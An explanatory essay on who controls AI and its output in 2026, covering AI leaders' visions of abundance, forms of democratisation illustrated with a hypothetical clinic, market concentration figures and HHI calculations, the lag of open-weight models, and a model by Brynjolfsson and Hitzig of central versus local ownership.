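# Who controls what AI produces: concentrated power, information control and distributed alternatives

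## What can be centralised or distributed when AI does much of the work?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to require human thought, such as writing, diagnosis, programming and planning. As AI takes on more of the world's work, someone has to decide what it makes, for whom and on what terms. For now, a small number of companies decide most of this, within whatever limits governments impose. Critics of this arrangement make three claims that they often conflate. The first is that few firms supply the technology. The second is that people who rely on these firms are unfree, because they are at the firms' mercy even when the firms behave well. The third is a prediction that the firms, or a government that takes them over, will abuse their position or make it permanent. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, the fact that a town has only one water company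 does not prove that its residents are unfree or that the company will eventually overcharge them.

### Models, weights, providers and agents

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and returns an output, such as the answer to a question or a summary of a medical file. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to change its behaviour. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and the companies that develop them mostly keep the weights on their own machines.

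Most people use AI through a provider, a company or state body that runs a model and sets the terms on which others use it. The customer sends a request over the internet, and the provider's computers run the model and send back an answer. The customer never handles the weights. The provider may not be the model's developer, since a hosting company can run someone else's open-weight model for paying customers.

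An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser, an email account or a database, so that it can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. In *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, Kirgis (2026) contrasts agents that build a working program from a plain description with earlier chatbots, "static oracles" that took in requests and returned text. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches human abilities in all areas.) Agents can considerably extend a provider's influence, from what its customers read to what is done in their name.

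### Who decides in the visions of abundance?

Several heads of AI companies predict an age of abundance, in which machines produce goods and services so cheaply that human labour no longer limits supply. They have said less about who would distribute this output than about how much there would be.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, speaks of "radical abundance", by which he mainly means scientific results. He expects a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, with cures for major diseases and new materials that solve the energy crisis through fusion or solar power (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). He has mostly left the question of distribution to others. In a 2025 Guardian interview, quoted in PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims*, he said that the gains must reach people fairly, "but that's more of a political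 question". When the interviewer asked how people could avoid surrendering their economic power to whoever controls the AI, Hassabis moved on to what should happen once society had shared the abundance well.

Hassabis returned to the subject in a July 2026 essay, asking what new economic models would "help everyone thrive in a post-scarcity world" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, he wanted the whole of society to deliberate on this question, not only technologists. Nobody has yet described a procedure for doing so. His safety proposal in the same essay was more detailed. He sketched a US standards body, funded mostly by industry and under federal oversight, with a review period of up to 30 days before a model's release.

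Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing humanoid robots, wrote in April 2026 that "checks issued by the Federal government" were the best way to deal with unemployment from AI. Straight Arrow's *Elon Musk wants the government to pay you* reprints the post. He calls the payment universal high income, an unconditional income well above subsistence, and he expects it to cause no inflation because robots and AI would raise output far faster than the money supply grows. Fortune (2026) notes that he has said little else about how it would work. Legislators would presumably set the amount, and could cut it. The robots would still belong to their owners, and Semafor's *Musk pitches 'universal high income'* notes how much money they stand to make for Musk.

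At the White House on 29 September 2026, Musk promised that everyone in the world could have better medical care than he has now. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called out. Musk replied that jobs had always changed (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). Many Americans get their health insurance through an employer, so the reporter was asking how the care would be distributed, which Musk's answer about technology did not address.

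Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, would give people the capability itself. Under what he calls universal basic provision, intelligence would be so cheap and plentiful that everyone would have something like a support team for their own projects. Someone else's post from April 2025 summed up his view as "Not cash. Capability", though Windows Central, which reproduces the post, adds that he accepts people will still need cash. The provider's decisions matter more under this scheme than under Musk's, because people can choose how to spend a cheque, but the provider decides what a service offers and can change it from week to week.

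In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects people to keep working for some time after AI can do most of any given job, because the part that AI cannot do becomes more valuable. In the long run, he thinks, AI will become so capable and cheap that this will no longer hold, and the present economic system will stop making sense. One possible replacement he lists is a large basic income, though he suspects it would be only a small part of the answer. Another is a capitalist economy of AI systems, which would give resources to people based on what the systems think it makes sense to reward, a judgment "ultimately derived from human values". Amodei offers this as one possibility among several, all with "tons of possible problems".

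The AI systems would make each decision, but with judgment acquired in training, so whoever trained them and chose whose values to draw on would already have decided for everyone. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a related but more concrete idea, in which AI agents trade with one another and auctions allocate resources fairly between them. An auction makes the rule public, but someone must still set each agent's budget, and the paper itself warns that an economy of agents could make inequality worse. Elsewhere in his essay, Amodei describes a different allocator, a coalition of democracies that would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Countries outside the coalition would receive those benefits on terms its members had set.

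Noreena Hertz, who leads research on AI at the UCL Policy Lab, compares several of these visions and objects that governments would share out the returns while "an extraordinarily wealthy few" kept the chips, models and platforms. She argues that ownership would matter even if the income were high, because owners rarely volunteer to dilute their holdings, countries that host no frontier AI company would have no such profits to draw on, and a payment does not replace the purpose that people find in work. The last reason concerns meaning more than control. The first two bear on whether people would receive the income at all, and the second seems the hardest to answer for people outside the United States and China. Hertz suggests an international fund, with a levy on the largest AI and cloud companies, and concedes that it would be politically difficult.

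### What a few can hold

"Control of AI" can mean control of computing hardware, a model's weights, the rules for its behaviour, information, or income, and each of these works differently.

Hardware means the chips and the data centres that house them. It is expensive, bulky and slow to build, and the weights cannot run without it. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them cheaply, so a developer's exclusive control of them depends on secrecy and good security. The rules of behaviour are the dispositions that a developer trains into a model and the standing instructions that a provider adds. They determine which requests the model refuses, what it recommends and whose instructions it follows when two people want different things. An edit to these rules can reach every customer on the same day.

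AI providers accumulate information. Depending on the contract, a provider can see what its users ask and what they do with the answers. It also knows what its unreleased models can do, which outsiders mostly do not. Income is the most familiar thing that can be centralised or distributed, and it consists of fees, profits and the rising value of shares.

A few firms may hold all of these at once, but different parties can also hold them separately. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up exclusive control of them and much of its control over the model's behaviour, because others can retrain it, while the owners of the data centres lose nothing. A government that taxes providers heavily redistributes the income but doesn't change who holds the rest. Market share figures are useful, but they don't show most of these differences.

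### Access, authorship, proceeds and a vote

Talk of "democratising AI" is similarly loose. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that people use the phrase for four goals: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. They warn against treating the whole idea as a matter of accessibility, and point out that the goals sometimes conflict. Their list can be adapted to AI-enabled work in general: people can share access to AI, authorship of the work, ownership of the proceeds, and a vote over the rules. Authorship, which replaces development, is the largest change. It means being able to decide what the work is for, alter the system that does it, and keep and move the result. People can have a good deal of it without ever developing a model.

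A small hypothetical clinic with two doctors, a nurse and a receptionist uses AI to manage patient records and triage patients, or sort them by urgency. When a patient gets in touch, an AI agent asks about their symptoms, looks up their file and offers a same-day appointment, a later one or an ambulance.

If the clinic only has access to the model, it must use it on terms that the provider sets and can change. The model may triage patients better than the staff could by themselves. But the provider could replace it overnight with a version that puts fewer people with chest pain on the same-day list, and the clinic might first learn of the change from its patients. The clinic could then complain or leave, but leaving would be hard if no rival's system could read its records.

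With authorship, the clinic could decide that triage should give more weight to patients who live alone, test the change on last winter's cases, and delay the provider's update until the doctors were satisfied with it. It could also take its records and its adjusted triage system elsewhere. Running an open-weight model on the clinic's own computer is one way to get this control, and a contract with a right to freeze a version and export everything would provide some of it. But two busy doctors can set a threshold badly, and there may be nobody else to catch the mistake.

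Ownership of the proceeds would bring the clinic, its staff or its patients part of the income that AI generates. The money might pay for a second nurse. It would not by itself let anyone at the clinic change the triage. How much control comes along with the money depends on the scheme, and Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, order the main proposals on just this basis:

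- Philanthropy gives recipients no control over the capital that produces the income.
- Universal basic income gives them very little: they can vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate the companies.
- With a sovereign wealth fund the state owns shares and can act as a shareholder, even in a firm that moves abroad.
- Universal basic capital puts assets in citizens' own hands, along with any shareholder votes that the assets carry.
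- At the far end, each citizen would own some equipment with a "kill switch", so that owners could turn machines off much as workers now withdraw their labour in a strike.

Trammell and Ho do not treat this as a strict ranking. A democratic wealth fund that used its shareholder votes aggressively might give citizens more say than millions of scattered small holdings. They also do not accept that transfers alone must fail. Developed countries already support many people whose labour the market values little, especially the elderly, and this could continue. This is a fair answer to Hertz's pessimism about owners. However, today's pensioners live among voters who still work and expect to grow old, and a population without paid work would have to rely on something else for support.

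Jacobs and Imas (2026), economists at Google DeepMind, make a related distinction in *Economic Policy for AGI*, rating eleven policies on welfare and, separately, on agency and democratic empowerment. A DeepMind research paper also called *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses twenty-four policies and recommends building on a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a threshold. That could help the clinic's poorer patients a great deal, but it would leave ownership unchanged. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has floated "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power to use, resell or donate, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. The clinic could run its triage on its share or sell it to pay the rent, so the scheme combines access with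 proceeds. Altman did not list changing the model among the uses.

Money can also come at a company's discretion, which means the company can stop giving it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, and announces two investments totalling $350 million. Of this, $200 million will pay for research on public policies, a substantial sum for research.

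A vote on the rules would give the clinic a say in questions that affect other clinics too, such as whether any medical model may tell a patient to stay at home before a doctor has seen the case. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) propose "Democracy Levels", milestones for judging how far an organisation has opened such decisions to democratic processes. They cite as first steps Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped draft principles for a model. In both, the company convened the public and made the final decisions. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, a 2024 survey, reviews the wider literature on participation and reports the criticism that such approaches give the public little chance to contest the industry's power itself. For example, the clinic might be able to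 vote on how cautious the triage model should be, but not on whether the regional health authority requires the clinic to use it.

Having control over your own model does not give you a vote on how other models are used. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that, of the four kinds of democratisation, publishing a model does least for the democratisation of governance, because it gives influence to researchers and developers and hardly any to the wider public. A clinic with its own copy of the weights would still have no say over the model that an insurer uses to reject its claims. Votes can also limit the clinic's control over its own model. If a majority votes that no model may rank patients by whether they live alone, the clinic loses that option, perhaps for good reasons.

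### When concentration becomes extreme

Not every shortfall in these four things is a catastrophe, and "concentration" can refer to anything from an expensive subscription to a dictatorship. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, describes the most severe cases. Following the sociologist Max Weber, it defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. Extreme AI-driven power concentration is a scenario with three parts. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, which may be economic, political, military or power over what people know and believe. Second, that power is enough to severely disempower a majority of people, and its holders use it to do so. Third, the result becomes "structurally entrenched", so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

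All three conditions must be present. A laboratory that pulls far ahead of its rivals meets the condition about acquiring power but may never meet the other two. A government that uses AI to watch and repress its citizens disempowers them, but its power is not entrenched if an election or a revolt can still remove it. Stead and Hobbs also require that someone exercise the power, which excludes the provider that could ruin the clinic but never does. Their definition does not try to settle whether such unused power already wrongs the clinic. That is a question about domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will.

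Their account of how actors acquire power includes uneven access to the best models and to hardware. It also includes a developer that makes its AI widely available but, because of how the market works, captures almost all of the economic benefit. OpenAI has acknowledged much the same risk. Its April 2026 policy paper argues that access to AI should be as basic as literacy or electricity, and proposes a public wealth fund and a formal role for employees in decisions about AI at work. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* quotes its warning that the gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI" even as use of the technology spreads.

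Wide access and concentrated control can grow together. Suppose that 100,000 clinics subscribe to the same triage service. Access is wide, but only the provider can change the triage rules. If another 100,000 clinics join, the provider gains their fees and perhaps their data, while each clinic's complaints carry less weight. Clinics are better protected when there are several good providers and switching between them, including moving records, is easy and inexpensive. A clinic that dislikes a change can then leave, which gives providers a reason to listen.

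## How concentrated is the supply of AI in 2026?

The clinic can shop around more easily when more companies could supply it, and the number of possible suppliers differs between layers of the industry. Few of these companies publish market shares, so most of the figures are outside estimates, including some by investors in the companies they rank.

### From chips to users

Analysts measure AI chips in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak speed as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total for five leading designers, according to the data graphics site Voronoi, in a series sponsored by the company Terzo. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and China's Huawei with 132,000. These figures are less certain than their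 precision suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which tracks the same five designers, gives most of its estimates a range of about a factor of two. Its estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon.

Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design chips but do not make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of their advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Huawei relies mainly on Chinese factories because US export controls keep it from using TSMC. A buyer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC.

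Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share of cloud revenue is a different measure, because Google and Meta use much of their capacity for their own products. Epoch AI is a research group with some commercial interest in the industry. It sells custom research and advertises on its home page that leaders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind trust it.

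Frontier developers mostly rent their computing power or get it from a parent company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use in December 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind's at 1.6 million, Anthropic's at 1.2 million, Meta's at 1 million and SpaceXAI's at 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. Google is also one of Anthropic's main competitors.

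The main challengers from outside the United States are Chinese. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Chinese companies are much further behind commercially. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

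The most quoted figure for business use is that three companies hold 88% of the market. It comes from a survey of 500 US executives by Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that, according to Dataconomy, led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and took part in another. Aigazine gives the survey's shares as roughly 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI, 21% for Google and 8% for Meta. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic at 32%, OpenAI at 25%, Google at 20% and Meta at 9%. OpenAI had held 50% at the end of 2023.

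Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), another venture capital firm, puts OpenAI first, with about 56% of large companies' spending on models in its survey. The Decoder points out that a16z invests in OpenAI, so each firm put a company it had invested in at the top. Bias need not explain the difference, because the a16z survey measured spending, while Menlo's mid-2025 figures measured usage. The a16z survey also covered only 100 executives, all from companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Those executives expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take a combined 89% of spending in 2026, almost exactly Menlo's total. This combined share is more believable than either ranking because two investors with opposite interests agree on it.

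OpenAI has a clear lead among consumers. Its ChatGPT app had reached 1 billion monthly users by June 2026, according to Sensor Tower data reported by Reuters and cited by New Space Economy. That figure doesn't measure market share, and many of these people presumably use other assistants too.

### One number for concentration

Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. It runs from almost 0, for a market of countless tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The US merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Menlo's shares for the end of 2025 give

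40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834.

The remaining 4% of the market could add at most 16 points to the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case about 3.5.

| Market | Shares (%) | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, five designers, late 2025 (Voronoi) | 65.6, 21.6, 5.0, 4.9, 2.9 | 4,820 | 2.1 |
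| The same without Google and Amazon | 89.2, 6.8, 4.0 | 8,020 | 1.2 |
| Business use, mid-2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 32, 25, 20, 9, 1 | 2,130 | 4.7 |
| Business use, end of 2025 (Aigazine) | 40, 27, 21, 8 | 2,830 | 3.5 |
| Business spending, expected for 2026 (The Decoder) | 53, 18, 18 | 3,460 | 2.9 |

All of these markets are highly concentrated by the American standard. The second row leaves out Google and Amazon because they designed their chips mainly for their own data centres, so a company buying chips in late 2025 had little choice but Nvidia. Buyers should have somewhat more choice as Google sells chips to outside customers such as Anthropic.

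The index does not measure how hard it is to leave a supplier. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes customers who have fitted their data, workflows, security procedures and staff skills to one company's products and would find it costly to move. He also argues that seemingly different suppliers can depend on the same infrastructure. The index counts Anthropic and Google as fully separate rivals, even though Anthropic runs largely on Google's and Amazon's computers. A shortage at TSMC would affect nearly every American provider at once.

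In other respects the index makes things look worse than they are. In the a16z survey, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both and could presumably shift work between them. Leadership also changes quickly. On Menlo's figures, OpenAI lost half its share in under two years, which would be unusual for an entrenched monopoly. The index also covers only the sellers of AI, not the concentration of decisions inside the firms that buy it.

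### What favours large suppliers

A frontier model is very expensive to develop but much cheaper to serve to one more customer. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. About half of its computing in 2025 went to research and training, which implies spending of roughly $8 billion, or $8 for each of its billion or so users. A newcomer with 10 million users would need to recover $800 from each to match that spending. But most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a rival that already knew what worked could spend far less.

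These returns to scale reinforce themselves. In the cycle Marciniak describes, computing power leads to better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. This spending now strains even the richest companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that spend more than their operations bring in have to draw on savings or raise outside money, which is easier for a company like Microsoft than for a start-up.

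Providers may also learn from what their customers do. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reports that Amazon uses this worry in its sales pitch, warning businesses about their "context exhaust", the prompts, code and data they send to an outside provider. Outsiders can't easily judge how much such data improves a model, and contracts often limit its use.

A company that already runs a search engine, an office suite or an operating system can put its assistant in front of people who never went looking for one. This advantage has limits. Meta has billions of users but only 8% of business use in Menlo's survey, while Anthropic, which owns no operating system or office suite, came first. But Anthropic did have help from established channels, since Amazon and Google sell its models through their clouds.

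### What helps challengers

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. The pace depends heavily on the task, and other figures from Epoch AI range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Falling prices help anyone satisfied with last year's capability, including small firms that build products on it. Reaching the frontier is still expensive because developers keep training larger models. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

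Challengers can also still rent computing power. Epoch AI says that most of the world's AI capacity probably does not go to the frontier developers, but that the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years.

A cheaper way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The follower pays for the better model's answers instead of repeating all the experiments behind it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. According to Miraflow, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate millions of conversations. Anthropic competes with all three, and the accusation does not establish how much of their progress came from copying. Distillation weakens a leader's advantage, but it still requires someone to build the better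 model first.

Open-weight releases go further, because any company with suitable hardware can then sell the same model. Hosts can compete on price and reliability, and customers can switch hosts without changing models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the lag is how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months, or 7 points.

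Open models lag further behind in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These estimates compare open models with closed ones that outsiders can test, so open models are presumably even further behind the laboratories' unreleased models.

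Releases in the second half of 2026 fit this pattern. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (also called weights) in July, and reported that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5, against 70.0 for Fable 5 and 73.0 for Sol. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 77.9 on the same test in results Amazon published in December. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, so if the test conditions were similar, an open-weight model passed Sol's July score within about four months.

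On some tests K3.1 Pro comes closer than that. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, as 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from the training, and the released version solves 81% of problems on a hard cyber test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Part of the gap in cyber skills may therefore be deliberate.

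Developers outside China now release large open-weight models too. Mistral, in Paris, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Ergo scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, below K3.1 Pro, but in Amazon's tests it cost $1.41 per task, compared with $1.58 for K3.1 Pro, and took about two-thirds as long. Amazon has a reason to give Ergo away because it is one of the five largest owners of AI computing, and customers who do not want to run the model themselves can pay Amazon to do it.

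### What it takes to run one

Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to serve Kimi K3 efficiently to many users, but the model can run on fewer. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on the site where developers share models, describes running it on 16. K3 stores each of its 2.8 trillion weights in about half a byte, so the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Sixteen chips with 141 gigabytes each provide about 2.3 terabytes, leaving about 0.9 terabytes for working memory. Ergo is smaller, and Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives its minimum as four of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the most compressed version and 16 for the full one. Chips of this class cost tens of thousands of dollars each, not including servers, electricity and staff.

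A hospital group or a medium-sized company could afford this, but the clinic could not. It could pay a hosting company to run K3.1 Pro, though the licence requires any business that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year to have an agreement with Moonshot. Otherwise, the clinic could run a smaller model on a computer in its office. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

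## Does AI make central decisions more efficient than local ones?

Suppose a hospital group buys the clinic and starts setting the triage rules for all its clinics from head office. The AI suppliers' market shares would not change, but the clinic's doctors would lose decisions they used to make. AI could encourage such takeovers by making it easier for a head office to know what is happening everywhere and act on it. Economists have argued for about a century over whether central decisions can be better than local ones. The most influential argument for local decisions is about knowledge.

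### Hayek's argument from knowledge

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could ever have that information, because it exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in many people's heads, and nobody can pass it all to a single mind.

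Hayek conceded that a panel of experts might gather the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will soon be gone. Such knowledge is useful only if the people who have it can act on it or take part in the decision. Sending it to the centre as statistics doesn't work, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

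People making local decisions also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that they learn it from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and people everywhere use less of it without having to know why the price rose.

Large companies also plan centrally for everyone inside them, and Hayek described monopoly as a "halfway house" between central planning and competition. His argument against central planning depends on limits to what people can communicate and how much one mind can take in. If machines relax those limits, his conclusion may no longer follow.

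### Two cafés and a headquarters

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to Hayek's argument if AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. They conclude that decisions would become much more centralised. Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist at Stanford. Zoë Hitzig was at OpenAI and the Harvard Society of Fellows when they presented the work (Hitzig and Brynjolfsson, workshop slides, 2025).

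The model involves two café managers and a headquarters. They first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they work together and bargain over the proceeds. Ownership matters because it determines what each party could do if the bargaining broke down. A manager who only works at the café couldn't keep trading without headquarters, as an owner could, and so has a weaker claim to the return on any extra effort.

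The model divides the proceeds using the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory. The formula considers every order in which the parties could arrive one at a time and averages what each party adds on arrival. Three parties can arrive in six orders, and the model assumes that managers can cooperate only through headquarters. In three of the orders, a given manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what he or she could produce alone. In one order the manager finds only headquarters there, and in two finds both of the others. The weights are therefore 1/2 for working alone, 1/6 for working with headquarters and 1/3 for all three working together.

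Whether central or local ownership is more efficient depends mainly on two numbers. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the return on effort, from 0 to 1, that a manager could still get with the café but without headquarters. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor, at least 1, by which the return grows when headquarters directs both cafés together, for example by buying ingredients for both.

Suppose an hour spent learning local tastes adds $60 when a manager works with headquarters and one café. If α is 0.3, the same hour adds $18 without headquarters. A manager who owns the café gets 60/6 + 18/2 = $19 from these two cases. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager has nothing to fall back on and the $18 disappears. But headquarters can now use both cafés, so the manager gets 60λ/6, or $10 times λ. The case in which all three cooperate adds the same amount under either arrangement.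 Central ownership therefore gives managers more reason to make an effort once λ exceeds 1.9. More generally, Proposition 1 states that central ownership produces more in total if

λ > 1 + 3α.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Even with λ at 1.5, central ownership could be more efficient if headquarters' extra effort were worth more than the effort the managers withheld.

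The model is narrower than its conclusion about decisions suggests. All three parties eventually cooperate, and the same efforts produce the same output whoever owns the cafés. When central ownership is more efficient, it is because people try harder, since the formula does not include any gain from headquarters making better decisions, such as choosing a better menu.

### When knowledge can leave the café

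Proposition 2 adds Hayek's local knowledge. Each manager knows things about the neighbourhood, and their café is useless to anyone without that knowledge. If managers cannot pass it on, owning the second café doesn't help headquarters bargain with the first manager, because headquarters lacks the second manager's knowledge. In the example, the hour of effort brings the manager $10 under central ownership and $19 under local ownership. Headquarters' incentives are the same in both cases, so local ownership is better, however large the potential gain from coordination.

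AI weakens this result by making knowledge easier to transfer. Software can read paper records, learn skills from transcripts of experienced workers' conversations, and find patterns that no human has noticed, as in fraud detection. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example, a shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office in Bentonville, Arkansas, may now know better from its sales data. Once the knowledge can move, headquarters can own it together with the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Local ownership is then no longer guaranteed to be better, and the outcome depends on how much coordination is worth.

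Some knowledge may be hard to move. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention rare situations with little data, signals such as a customer's expression, and tastes too unusual to predict. A receptionist who notices that a regular patient sounds confused on the phone has this kind of knowledge, unless the hospital group records and analyses the calls. In their slides, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson answer that this objection "fights the premise of the workshop", which was about AI powerful enough to transform the economy. That is a fair reply, but it means their conclusion applies only as far as AI can do the ordinary work of running a café or a clinic, including the parts that nobody has written down.

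### How much can headquarters handle?

Even a headquarters with all the knowledge may be unable to act on it, because people can consider only so much at once. Proposition 3 extends the model to N cafés, of which headquarters can process K. If all the managers are alike, central ownership wins if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α at 0.3, the second part of the formula is 1 + 0.3 × 11/9, or about 1.37. The first part falls from 5 to 1 as headquarters' capacity rises from two cafés to ten.

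| Cafés headquarters can process (K), out of 10 | Coordination gain λ must exceed, if α = 0.3 | The same, if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

To meet this condition, coordination would have to make effort almost seven times as productive at the lowest capacity, but only 37% more productive at full capacity. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K because a model can read hundreds of pages at once and look up further records when needed. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might be better even below these thresholds.

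The fall is steep in large part because the equations assume that a café headquarters owns but cannot process contributes nothing when its manager works with headquarters alone. If such a café contributed as much as an ordinary single café, the threshold at a capacity of two would be about 2.8 instead of 6.8. More capacity would still favour headquarters, but much less strongly.

Capacity may also stop rising before it covers every café. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, Alex Farach (2026) models managers who spend some of their time on each person they supervise. AI can take over the routine part, but some consequential decisions still need a person. In a newsroom, for example, AI can draft the routine briefs while an editor decides whether to run a contested story. If each worker takes up 10% of a manager's time, the manager can supervise ten people. If AI can cut that to no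 less than 2%, the manager can supervise at most 50, however much AI the firm adds.

Farach, who works at Microsoft, assumes this minimum without measuring it. It would disappear for any decision a firm was willing to leave to a machine, and shrink where the firm could cheaply try several options before committing to one. The limit on central control would then depend partly on which decisions people insist on making themselves. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly argue that the public may want to keep judges and pilots in charge even if machines perform better.

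### Cookies and supermarkets

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said that the store manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and its central managers decided which items each store would stock and how many of each.

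Large chains took over much of American retailing in the same period. The four largest firms' share of the sector rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of retail sales and employment fell from about half to about a third. Other research that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite finds that firms that spend heavily on information technology tend to grow larger.

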